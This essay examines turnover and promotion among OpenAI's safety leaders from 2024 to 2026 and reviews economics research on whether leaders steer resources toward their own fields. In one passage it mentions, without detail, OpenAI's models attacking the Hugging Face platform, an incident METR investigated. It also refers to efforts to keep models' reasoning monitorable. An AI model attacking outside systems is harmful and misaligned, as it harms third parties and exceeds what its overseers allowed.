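- Mid-2024: OpenAI reassigned Madry. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng then oversaw preparedness, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).
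- August 2024: Schulman, who had taken over the alignment work, left for Anthropic. Fortune (2024) named seven other researchers who had gone.
- September 2024: Sam Altman put Joshua Achiam in charge of a new mission alignment team.
- October 2024: Miles Brundage left, and OpenAI divided his AGI Readiness team among other groups, as ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI* reported.
- November 2024: Weng left, and Johannes Heidecke succeeded her as head of safety systems.
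- Early 2025: Candela gave up preparedness and became, in his own words, an intern on a healthcare team, Obsolete reported. He later ran recruiting.
- Around the end of 2025: Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health, left OpenAI. In *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* (Brandom, 2026), her exit is an example of Anthropic drawing alignment researchers away.
- February 2026: Dylan Scandinaro arrived from Anthropic as head of preparedness. The same month brought news that OpenAI had disbanded the mission alignment team and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became "chief futurist".
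- July 2026: Achiam, Heidecke and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, all left or announced that they would.
- August 2026: The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had closed the preparedness team, which OpenAI denied. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left after less than a year.

Most of the researchers moved to other teams when theirs closed, so their work didn't necessarily end. Gizmodo's generous reading is that the industry is immature and OpenAI keeps finding that it needs safety work at different points in development. But each change gave the researchers a new manager, who had to learn what they had done before deciding whether they deserved a promotion. A three-year safety project could have had three or four managers.

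In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness at a base salary of $550,000 plus equity, SiliconANGLE reported. That is above the upper limit in xAI's safety advertisements, which suggests that OpenAI did not always treat safety leadership as a minor job. The high salary may also mean that few people wanted the job, which had not been permanently filled for months.

Leike's resignation is the best-known evidence that safety had low status at OpenAI. On 17 May 2024, he wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He added that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, and that his team had struggled to get compute.

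He was in a good position to know because he ran the team. However, he was complaining about priorities and resources, and didn't say that OpenAI had refused to promote safety researchers. He soon joined Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, to lead similar work. He repeated the criticism to the Financial Times in August 2026, more than two years after he had last worked at OpenAI.

### The merger of July 2026

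Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and became head of safety systems. In that role he was responsible for work ranging from alignment methods to tests for dangerous abilities. In the second week of July 2026, he told colleagues that he was leaving. Zeff, who broke the story for WIRED, reported that Heidecke's departure followed a reorganisation meant to integrate safety and research.

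Mark Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, would be interim head of safety systems and report to Glaese. Stan described Glaese's role as newly created, but Weng had held the same title for about three months in 2024. Stan also counted this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

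Chen argued for the change because OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them sooner after training, which left the safety teams with more to coordinate and less time to do it. He told WIRED that safety needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

There is a good case for putting safety researchers on the teams that train models. Researchers who help train a model can change the data and the rewards, while those who first see it when it is nearly finished can add filters or ask for a delay. They may also get compute more easily if their manager controls some. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) adds that a central risk team can become a place where colleagues file warnings without acting on them.

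The case for independence is about who settles disagreements. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, a newsletter article on the change, points out that Glaese reports to Chen. If Jain's team wanted to delay a model, the dispute would go first to Glaese and then to Chen, who are both responsible for the research that produced it. They would presumably also have a say in whether the people asking for the delay are promoted. Someone who wants a promotion might then raise fewer objections, even if managers never punished anyone for objecting.

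Other industries have faced this problem. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, the accident investigation board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority with no responsibility for schedules or costs. The board worried that engineers who had to keep a programme on time would gradually accept dangers they should have fixed.

A lab could put safety researchers inside its research teams and still have someone else approve releases. OpenAI already had a group that could do this, the Safety Advisory Group. In 2025, a spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had consolidated "all governance" of safety under the group, chaired by Agarwal. She left in July 2026, the month of the merger. Approval would be independent only if her successor could refuse a release and did not depend on the research leaders for promotion.

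OpenAI's behaviour in the following weeks fits both sides of the argument. The Next Web reported that in early August the company slowed its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached a level OpenAI called critical. So the new structure didn't prevent a delay. But OpenAI hasn't said who made the decision, and its models' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had just given everyone an unusually strong reason for caution.

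The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut its preparedness team at the end of July and given the team's work to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The dispute is partly about wording, since in both accounts different people are in charge of different dangers. Scandinaro, who had run preparedness for about five months, moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves.

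OpenAI's reply is also the best evidence of who got Heidecke's job, because a spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety", without "interim", on 18 August. OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced a separate permanent appointment since, so Jain was probably still in charge in December 2026. If so, OpenAI promoted a safety researcher from its own staff who was already an experienced safety leader, though the post is two levels below the chief research officer.

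### The dismissals of October 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Both sides agree that the dismissals were related to how the three handled information, but they disagree about whether the three broke any rules and what the real reason was.

When The Wall Street Journal reported the firings, OpenAI said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", breaking its policies and the trust its work depended on. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) summarised the Journal's report that the information had allegedly gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

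On 9 October, OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company also told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. OpenAI did not connect the dismissals to the Hugging Face investigation.

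The three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, replied in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that at the time they had acted within their jobs and the company's norms, and that OpenAI was still developing some of the relevant policies. They also denied leaking information for an article in The Information about a new kind of model whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. They argued that the article had harmed their own work on getting companies to limit such models.

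Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He also said that talking to METR was his job.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before he shared anything, and he understood that senior people at OpenAI supported the work. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety above its short-term interests.

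Wang helped lead OpenAI's programme of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She said she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

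Neither side has published enough to settle this. OpenAI has not released its investigation's findings or the policies it relied on, though it may have legal or privacy reasons for keeping a personnel case confidential. The three have given more detail, but they are defending their own reputations and may not know everything the investigators found. They may have broken clear rules, OpenAI may have strictly enforced unclear ones, or their views on safety may have influenced the decision. The reasons may also differ from person to person.

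It would help to know whether OpenAI dismisses or only warns capabilities researchers who share similar information with, for example, a supplier or a university. Dismissals would make OpenAI's explanation more convincing, while warnings would give the three a stronger case that their field mattered.

Whoever is right, safety staff may be at greater risk than other researchers of losing their jobs for misjudging what they may disclose. Korbak and Balesni had to talk to outside organisations about sensitive matters to do their jobs, whereas someone who improves a training method can usually keep everything inside the company. The more a lab relies on outside evaluators, the more of its safety staff have to make these judgements. Clear rules and protections for staff who raise concerns would reduce the risk.

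Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR or restrict outside evaluators. That has not happened so far. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce were starting assessments from inside the company. This is some evidence that OpenAI was not trying to get rid of outside scrutiny, but it doesn't explain why the three lost their jobs.

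David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team, also resigned the same week and wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he wanted the kind of precautions the nuclear industry takes.

### Are safety careers riskier?

Leaders of all kinds leave these companies, so the many departures among safety leaders don't by themselves show that leading safety is a risky career move. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba left Elon Musk's AI company within days of each other in February 2026, and Tech Brew (2026) noted that Musk made it sound as though he had pushed them out. Brandom reported that three top executives left Thinking Machines Lab in January and went straight to OpenAI. The Financial Times article *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*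 linked other exits to a loss of resources for experimental research, most of which has little to do with safety.

Business leaders have left OpenAI just as fast. Denise Dresser announced her departure as chief revenue officer in August 2026, after eight months in the job. Business Insider had counted twelve executives who left that year. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) quoted a source who saw the departures as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders before the company went public. The safety leaders left in the same few weeks, so some of them may have left for the same reason as Dresser.

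In *Reflections on OpenAI*, French-Owen attributed about 70% of leaders' departures to how much their jobs had changed as the company grew. For example, someone who enjoyed leading ten researchers may not want to manage two hundred.

French-Owen's figure is one well-placed engineer's guess, made a year before the departures of 2026. It also covers all leaders together, so it could be right for OpenAI as a whole even if the critics are right about safety leaders. Suppose a fifth of the departing leaders worked on safety and all of them left over a disagreement. The overall figure would still be 70% if growth explained seven in eight of the other departures.

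The table lists nine people who led safety or capabilities work at OpenAI at the start of 2024, and what had happened to them by the end of the year. It leaves out Sutskever because he belongs in both groups.

| Leader | Main responsibility in January 2024 | Outcome by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Safety: superalignment | Left in May |
| Aleksander Madry | Safety: preparedness | Moved to other research |
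| Lilian Weng | Safety: safety systems | Promoted in August, left in November |
| Miles Brundage | Safety: policy research, then AGI readiness | Left in October |
| Mira Murati | Capabilities: chief technology officer | Resigned in September |
| Bob McGrew | Capabilities: research | Resigned in September |
| Barret Zoph | Capabilities: post-training | Resigned in September |
| Jakub Pachocki | Capabilities: director of research | Promoted in May |
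| Mark Chen | Capabilities: research on new abilities | Promoted in September |

Three of the four safety leaders left, as did three of the five capabilities leaders, which is almost no difference. The groups differ more in what happened to those who stayed. Two capabilities leaders rose to the top research posts, while the one remaining safety leader moved out of safety. This difference could easily be chance. If two of the nine leaders had been chosen at random to stay and rise, both would have come from the capabilities side 28% of the time.

 

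The year was also unusual because it began weeks after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, in which Leike's co-leader took part. Several of these nine may have left because of that crisis, regardless of what they worked on.

Since 2023, six people have led one of OpenAI's main safety teams for a period with reasonably clear dates. Their time in the post was about 5 months for Scandinaro, about 9 each for Madry and Candela, 10 for Leike, about 17 for Achiam and about 20 for Heidecke. The median is between 9 and 10 months. By contrast, Pachocki had been chief scientist for at least 28 months by September 2026 and was still in the job.

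These figures are a better measure of how long safety posts lasted than of how long the people in them stayed at OpenAI. Madry, Candela, Achiam and Scandinaro lost or gave up a safety post while staying at the company, and Achiam spent nine years there. Safety leadership at OpenAI looks unstable, but leading a team briefly doesn't mean a failed career. Leike, Schulman and Vallone moved to Anthropic, and OpenAI hired Scandinaro from Anthropic, so experienced safety leaders have been able to find good jobs at rival labs.

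A proper test would need the start and end dates of every research leadership post at several labs, including those held by people who never made the news. It would compare safety and capabilities leaders of similar rank who were in post in the same months, and calculate the share of each group that left each month. Averaging only finished tenures would be misleading because it would leave out people who are still in post, such as Pachocki. The test would also have to separate dismissals, resignations, sideways moves and promotions, and record whether people gained or lost authority and pay in their next job. The labs have most of these dates in their personnel records, but outsiders mainly learn about the departures that somebody chose to announce.

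## Do research leaders favour the kind of work they came from?

Studies of other industries and of academic science suggest that people with authority favour the fields they know, partly because they are better at judging work in those fields. It is harder to tell how much of a change in direction comes from a new leader, because a board that already wants the change may pick a leader who favours it.

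Hambrick and Mason argued in *Upper Echelons* (1984) that the backgrounds of top managers partly predict an organisation's strategy and performance. Executives can't attend equally to everything that bears on a decision, so their experience and values affect what they notice and how they interpret it.

Under this theory, leaders could give safety research less of the budget without disliking it. Suppose a leader who spent years on pre-training has enough chips for one of two projects. One would test a new way of ordering the training data, and the other would look for signs that a model is deceiving its users. The leader can picture the first project's experiments, knows who could run them and would recognise failure early. The second may look vague by comparison. The theory predicts that a leader from interpretability would be more likely to choose the second project if given the same choice.

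*Managerial Style and Attention*, by Dessein and Santos, gives a reason why this effect might be large in some organisations and small in others. In their mathematical model, managers with limited attention allocate it in ways that magnify small initial differences in expertise when the environment is complex, so two similar managers can end up running very different companies. Those differences shrink in simpler environments, where managers allocate their attention differently. A lab with hundreds of projects competing for compute is presumably closer to the complex case.

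### Executives who change companies

If research spending was unusually high at an executive's previous company and rises at the new one when they join, the executive may be the cause. *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) followed just over 500 top executives across about 600 large American companies between 1969 and 1999. Each executive had worked at two or more companies for at least three years each.

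They first predicted a company's research and development spending from its usual level, the year, and the company's size, profits and cash flow. These factors explained 78% of the variation. Adding the identity of the chief executives raised the figure to 79%, and adding finance chiefs and other top executives raised it to 83%. So the company and the year explained far more of the variation than the identity of the executives did.

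Bertrand and Schoar also checked whether executives took their spending habits with them when they changed companies. For each unit of unexpected research spending at an executive's first company, the second company spent about 0.65 units more than expected. In the three years before the executive arrived at the second company, the figure was 0.09, though even that may not be due to chance alone. Most of the extra spending therefore seems to have started after the executive arrived.

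This evidence is about how much companies spend on research, not which research they choose. It also covers only outside hires, whereas a lab's promotion criteria apply to existing staff.

Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial “style”*, tried to reproduce this result and usually got weaker effects. They then randomly assigned executives in the data to companies where they had never worked, and the same method produced effects generally as strong as those in the real data. Part of the rise from 78% to 83% may therefore come from adding hundreds of terms to the equation, which can improve the fit even if executives have no effect.

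### Did the board already want the change?

Even if the pattern is real, a selection effect could explain it. A board may decide to spend more on research and then hire someone known for doing that, so its decision explains both the new leader's background and the new budget. Bertrand and Schoar acknowledge that companies don't hire executives at random and say they are not estimating executives' causal effects. Their timing test doesn't rule out selection, because a board may wait for the new leader before it changes anything.

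If leaders impose their own preferences, a lab that promotes people for shipping could end up with less safety research than its board wanted. If boards instead choose leaders to carry out a plan, the lab gets roughly the research its board wanted, and changing its promotion criteria would achieve little unless the board also changed its mind.

Sudden deaths and illnesses help to show whether leaders impose their own preferences or boards replace leaders to change policy, because boards don't time these departures to fit a new strategy. In the first case, company policy should change unusually often after such departures, since successors bring their own preferences. In the second, the big changes should mostly follow departures that the board brought about.

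Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, found the second pattern in a large set of American companies. When chief executives left for reasons unrelated to the company, its policy varied no more than usual afterwards. After other departures, policy changes were abnormally large, especially when the company probably had many candidates to choose from. They concluded that leaders can have real effects, but that boards anticipate those effects when making the appointment. Their evidence also suggested that executives don't carry a style from one employer to the next, which contradicts Bertrand and Schoar.

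The leader may still matter, since a board that wants a new direction may be unable to get it without the right person. The test is also limited because the board chooses the successor, even though the death happens by chance. A cautious board could replace a dead chief executive with someone very similar, and policy would then stay the same even if leaders had a great deal of influence over it.

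### Chief executives who are inventors

*Inventor CEOs* (Islam and Zein, 2020) comes closer to the question about labs because it looks at which technologies a company worked on. It identifies chief executives of American high-technology companies who held at least one patent in their own name. A 2018 draft of the study covers 543 companies between 1992 and 2008 and includes 150 inventor chief executives.

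Patent offices sort inventions into technology classes. Islam and Zein used these to compare a company's patents inside and outside the classes in which its chief executive had worked as an inventor. The company produced 22% more patents in the chief executive's own classes. Those patents were worth $549,000 more on average and were more likely to be among the most cited 1%.

The higher value of these patents suggests that companies favoured their leader's field because the inventors chose better projects there or ran them better. A chief executive who approved weak projects out of loyalty to an old field would lower the average value of its patents. But an average can hide some favouritism. The best projects in the field might be excellent while the last few approved were worse than projects the company rejected elsewhere.

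Islam and Zein also studied changes of leader caused by sudden deaths, health problems and similar events. When a non-inventor replaced an inventor, the company's patents became fewer and less valuable in the classes where the old leader had experience, relative to classes where that leader had none. This is the best evidence in these studies that a leader's technical background changes the direction of a company's research. But the board chose the successor, and a board that passed over other inventors may already have been losing interest in the technology.

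Patents are also an imperfect guide to budgets. Almost half of the inventor chief executives kept patenting while running the company, so some of the extra patents in their field may be their own work.

Islam and Zein's result seems to conflict with that of Fee and colleagues, who found nothing unusual after unplanned departures. Both results could hold if new leaders leave a company's broad policies alone but move effort from one technology to another. For a lab, the important change is this movement of effort, since a research leader could halve the safety teams' share of compute while keeping total compute fixed.

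Researchers disagree about whether companies led by inventors explore more. Bostan and Mian (2019), in *Inventor Chief Executive Officers and Firm Innovation*, found that they do. These companies produced both more highly cited patents and more uncited ones, as one would expect under leaders who tolerate failure. Harrison, Boivie and colleagues (2024), in *Inventor CEO involvement and firm exploitative and exploratory innovation*, argue that inventors who stay closely involved in the technical work lead their companies to build on what they already know. They expect this most from founders and other insiders. If they are right, a promoted research leader who still directs experiments is more likely to keep a lab on familiar work than an outsider who delegates them.

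### Bias or better judgement?

A leader who funds a lot of work in their own field may be biased towards it, or may know which of its projects are good. Danielle Li separated these explanations in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), a study of grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

In the model that Li set out in a 2013 draft, a reviewer advises a committee on whether to fund an application. The committee could instead spend the money on something of value *U*. If the application is outside the reviewer's field, the reviewer recommends it when its expected quality is greater than *U*. If it is in their own field, they have a clearer idea of its quality, but they also get a private benefit *B* from seeing it funded. They then recommend it when

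expected quality > *U* − *B*

The committee knows which applications are in the reviewer's field. As long as *B* is small, the committee does best to follow the reviewer's advice on them, because the reviewer's knowledge improves its decisions more than the bias harms them. If *B* is too large, the committee learns nothing useful from the recommendation and funds none of these applications.

A research leader's bias toward their own field makes every project in it more likely to be funded, good or bad, while their expertise makes good projects more likely to be funded and bad ones less likely. The chances of funding below are invented to show the difference.

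| Decision-maker | Weak project | Strong project |
|---|---|---|
| Neither expert nor biased | 30% | 50% |
| Biased towards the field | 40% | 60% |
| Expert in the field | 20% | 60% |
| Expert and biased | 30% | 70% |

Someone who looked only at strong projects could not tell the biased decision-maker from the expert, because the success rate would be 60% under both. They would also need to know what happened to the weak projects, including those that were never funded.

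Li managed this for almost 100,000 applications. Scientists who apply for large NIH grants have often done much of the work already, and they tend to publish it even if they don't get the grant. Li matched application titles to papers the same scientists published soon afterwards, and used citations to those papers to measure quality.

Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant's field if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years. Reviewers probably cite good scientists more often, so a simple comparison would confuse closeness with quality. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had the same number of close reviewers but differed in how many of those reviewers were permanent committee members. Permanent members have more influence than temporary ones.

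Each additional permanent member whose work was close to an applicant's raised that applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as an increase of a quarter of a standard deviation in the application's quality. The effect is small, since a 20% chance would become about 20.6%. The reviewers were biased towards their own fields, but they were also better at picking out the good applications in them. Li estimated that treating applicants with close reviewers as if no influential reviewer knew their field would lower the quality of funded research by 2% to 3%.

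The advantage of expertise is therefore narrow, and Li writes in the published abstract that it only "weakly" outweighs the bias. The estimate also assumes that citations measure quality equally well in every field. Even a small average loss can matter a lot to outsiders. Li told the American Economic Association, for *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), that a field that looks like a club may put off newcomers altogether.

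Reviewers are sometimes harsher on applicants whose work is closer to their own. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) describes an experiment with anonymous applications that found this. The reason may be that reviewers who know a method well also know how it goes wrong. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) reviews the randomised experiments on peer review but still describes research into its causes and effects as limited.

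Li's distinction shows how leaders with no bias could still come to undervalue research outside their own field. Suppose a leader from capabilities research is an expert there and a novice in safety research, and funds proposals at the rates in the table. If half the proposals in each field are weak, the leader funds 40% of the proposals in both, so the split looks fair. But three in eight of the funded safety projects are weak, compared with one in four of the capabilities projects. A few years later, the safety projects will have achieved less, and the leader could honestly conclude that safety research deserves less compute.

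### When a leading scientist dies

Leaders may also influence research without turning anyone down. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent biomedical scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. It used the wording and subject labels of papers to identify 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked, and compared these subfields with similar ones whose eminent scientists had not died.

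After a star scientist died, the star's co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Their output of papers in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%. Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but used ideas from outside it.

These deaths are a cleaner test than most changes of chief executive, because no board appoints a successor to lead a scientific field. About 41% of them were sudden. Expected deaths gave similar results to sudden ones, even though a dying scientist might have had time to promote a favoured colleague.

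The stars had seldom used formal power to keep others out. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on NIH funding panels and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that outsiders had stayed away because they didn't want to challenge someone so eminent. They also found tentative evidence that fewer outsiders entered the field when the star's collaborators had influence over grants or journals.

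Something similar could happen in a lab if researchers guess what the leader wants and propose only that. Safety proposals might then have the same approval rate as others in the leader's records, because researchers never submitted the ones they thought had little chance.

However, the stars seem to have kept independent scientists out of their subfield, whereas a lab leader's field will grow if researchers move into it to please the leader. The newcomers also didn't publish more papers overall, because they gave up other work to enter the subfield. The study is good evidence that one person can affect who works on a subject and with what ideas, but it doesn't show that people in charge make their own subject grow.

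### How much of this applies to a frontier lab?

A typical NIH committee has 25 to 50 members, so one sympathetic reviewer can't change much. At OpenAI, Mark Chen says, two people rank about 300 projects. In Li's model, a leader who decides alone is both the reviewer and the committee, so no one else discounts the leader's judgement when the bias gets too large, unless the chief executive intervenes. Bias and expertise could both have much bigger effects in a lab than at the NIH.

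Very large training runs make it harder for outsiders to pursue work that a leader doesn't support. A biologist with an unfashionable idea can apply for a grant, but a lab researcher who can't get compute has to persuade somebody else or leave. Good results on small models may help, but not if the work is meant to prevent something that small models don't do. Azoulay and colleagues expected insiders to take over more often in fields that depend on expensive equipment. They could check this only roughly, in subfields with many clinical trials, where the effects were about the same size but the estimates were imprecise.

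Commercial pressure might leave leaders less room to follow their own tastes. Azoulay and colleagues doubted that their results would hold in industry, because two people with very different backgrounds may fund the same project if customers are demanding it. But the companies Islam and Zein studied also had customers and competitors, and they still did more work in their leaders' fields. Commercial pressure also makes it more likely that a company chose its leader to suit plans it already had.

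Li's measure of quality would be the hardest part of the method to repeat. Li could count citations for every application, but there is no common measure for a cheaper way to train a model and a safeguard against a rare failure. Even with a lab's complete records of proposals and decisions, it would be hard to tell whether a leader who preferred the cheaper training method was biased or right. It would be more practical to compare decisions within safety research, by checking whether leaders who have done such research are better than other leaders at choosing projects whose results other safety researchers later use.

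## Inside the labs, do resources follow the leader's background or the market?

A frontier lab may fund one kind of research over another because its leaders favour the field they came from, or because competition and the need for revenue would push any leader to the same choice. These explanations are hard to tell apart because a lab under commercial pressure tends to pick leaders who have shipped models. The best tests are cases where a lab changed course under the same leader, cut work in the leader's own field, or made the same change as a lab with a different leader.

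| What changed | Research leaders before and after | What commercial pressure would lead us to expect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gave its superalignment team far less compute than it had promised, 2023–24 | Sutskever lost influence in November 2023, and Pachocki replaced him in May 2024 | Little compute for long-term work after ChatGPT's success |
| OpenAI cut exploratory projects, 2025–26 | Pachocki and Chen throughout | A focus on language models, coding and business customers |
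| Meta moved from open research to building models, 2023–25 | LeCun and Pineau, then Wang | A shift soon after ChatGPT appeared |
| Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules, reported in 2025 | Hassabis throughout | More secrecy as rivals caught up |
| Anthropic redirected its interpretability research, 2026 | Olah, apparently throughout | Shorter projects with a clear use, or less funding |

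Most of the evidence comes from journalists' anonymous sources and from the labs themselves. No lab has published its compute spending by project.

### What any leader would face

A lab can spend too little on safety even if nobody there undervalues it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that sells access to its language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider first decides how much to spend making the model safer, then bargains with each firm over the fee. Each firm can add its own safety training before competing for customers. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers, but the provider loses nothing directly. The provider therefore profits from safety only through higher fees, and the firms keep part of the benefit.

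Suppose some extra safety training would cost the provider $6 million and save the firms $10 million in accidents. If bargaining gives the provider half the saving, it would earn $5 million and lose $1 million, so it doesn't do the training. Together, the provider and the firms would have gained $4 million.

Tsoy concludes that the provider may invest less than is best for the industry's profits or the market as a whole. The competing firms generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profits, probably because a firm with fewer accidents can take business from its rivals. The model covers only minor errors that more training can reduce, not catastrophes. The provider's incentive to prevent a catastrophe would probably be even weaker, because most of the victims would never have paid it a fee.

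Competition between labs is another reason. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each choose how much of their compute to put into capabilities research. A catastrophe at one lab would ruin all three, but each counts only its own loss, and a faster lab is more likely to win a commercial prize. With Gan's numbers, the racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months at the pace that is best for the three labs as a group. If only one lab slowed down, its rivals would slow only part of the way.

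These models leave out the backgrounds of the people in charge. They assume that every company maximises its returns, so a former safety researcher would make the same choices as anyone else. Gan also set the strength of competition so that racing labs would put half their compute into capabilities research. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to produce that result, but not that it is that strong.

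### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This was less than it sounded, because the 20% applied only to the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. According to a source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of it in the fourth year. If the team had received 5% of the 2023 amount each year while OpenAI's total compute doubled every year, its share of the total would have fallen to about 0.6% by the fourth year.

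Kahn's half-dozen sources all said the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. If OpenAI had planned to provide most of it in the fourth year, it had not yet broken its promise when it dissolved the team in May 2024. But OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected the team's requests for "flex" compute, extra capacity that researchers can ask for between quarterly budgets. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

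Ilya Sutskever's loss of power allows a rough before-and-after comparison. He co-led the team and was chief scientist, but he never returned to work after voting to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. Five sources said the team's problems getting compute then worsened. Without him, nobody on the team had enough influence to argue successfully for its share. Another source said the problems had been there from the start.

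Both accounts could be true. Commercial pressure fits the original shortage better, since ChatGPT had come out just over seven months before the promise and OpenAI needed chips to serve its users and train its next models. The later decline fits better with the loss of Sutskever, who was a powerful sponsor. But his background doesn't explain why he supported the team, because he had made his name in capabilities research.

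After Jan Leike, the team's other leader, resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI had to "keep elevating" its safety work. According to Kahn, their plan emphasised testing models under development much more than theories about how to make future models safe. Such testing also helps a company release its next model, so a leader would favour it whether guided by the market or by experience of shipping models.

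### What OpenAI cut in 2026

OpenAI narrowed its work in late 2025 and 2026, and competition explains the timing better than a change of research leader, because Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen had led its research since 2024. Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's model on independent benchmarks, and in December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. In March 2026, Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told staff that the company could not miss its chance "because we are distracted by side quests". Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise* reported that Altman and Chen were choosing what to cut, and that executives considered Anthropic's rise a "wake-up call".

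OpenAI announced the end of Sora, its video generator, later that month. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) attributed the decision to the demand for compute, the turn towards business customers and a possible stock-market listing. Sora had also drawn complaints about deepfakes and copyright. Quartz (2026) cited a TechCrunch report that Sora cost about $1 million a day to run.

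Sora's closure is the case that most favours the market explanation. The Sora app had gone viral after its launch in September 2025, and it was close to Chen's old field, since he had worked on the image generator DALL-E. If leaders mainly funded what they knew, or if a launch guaranteed resources, Sora should have done well. But the Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter who said that, even before the closure, the Sora and DALL-E teams felt neglected because their work seemed less relevant to ChatGPT. The account came from the Financial Times, which based it partly on interviews with ten current and former employees.

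OpenAI kept some long-term work in the field. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reported that the company would move Sora's team to projects such as robotics and world models, which learn to predict how an environment changes. Bill Peebles, who had led Sora, still left in April. He argued that this kind of research needs protection from a company's main product priorities.

Simo is more likely than Chen or Pachocki to have changed OpenAI's direction. She ran the Facebook app and then the grocery delivery company Instacart before joining in 2025. 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), a Chinese-language article on the departures, cites The Information's report that some employees thought her arrival had shifted power from research to product teams. The article also reports that OpenAI merged a science team of about ten people into the Codex team.

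However, OpenAI probably hired Simo because it already wanted more revenue. The months after she left would be a better test of her influence. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* reported that she told staff in July 2026 she would step down because her chronic illness had worsened. Her reason for leaving had nothing to do with strategy, so a return to exploratory research afterwards would suggest that the cuts had depended on her. Brockman's comments in August give little sign of such a return. Axios quoted him as saying that the new head of revenue would turn what OpenAI had learned into "repeatable execution".

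The Irish Times also describes a dispute that fits the leader explanation better. Jerry Tworek, who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, wanted to study how a model could keep learning from new data without forgetting what it already knew. People close to him said OpenAI's leaders refused him more staff and compute, and that this ended in a stand-off with Pachocki. Others familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's approach and thought OpenAI's existing language-model architecture was more promising. Tworek left in January 2026.

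Pachocki had led the pre-training of GPT-4, so he chose the approach he knew best. Customers and investors wanted better models but had no reason to care which architecture produced them, so he had some choice. He may have been biased towards his own field, or he may have been right about which approach would work. Tworek's successful work on reasoning models did not get him the resources he wanted, which is some evidence against the view that shipping earns researchers the freedom to choose their research.

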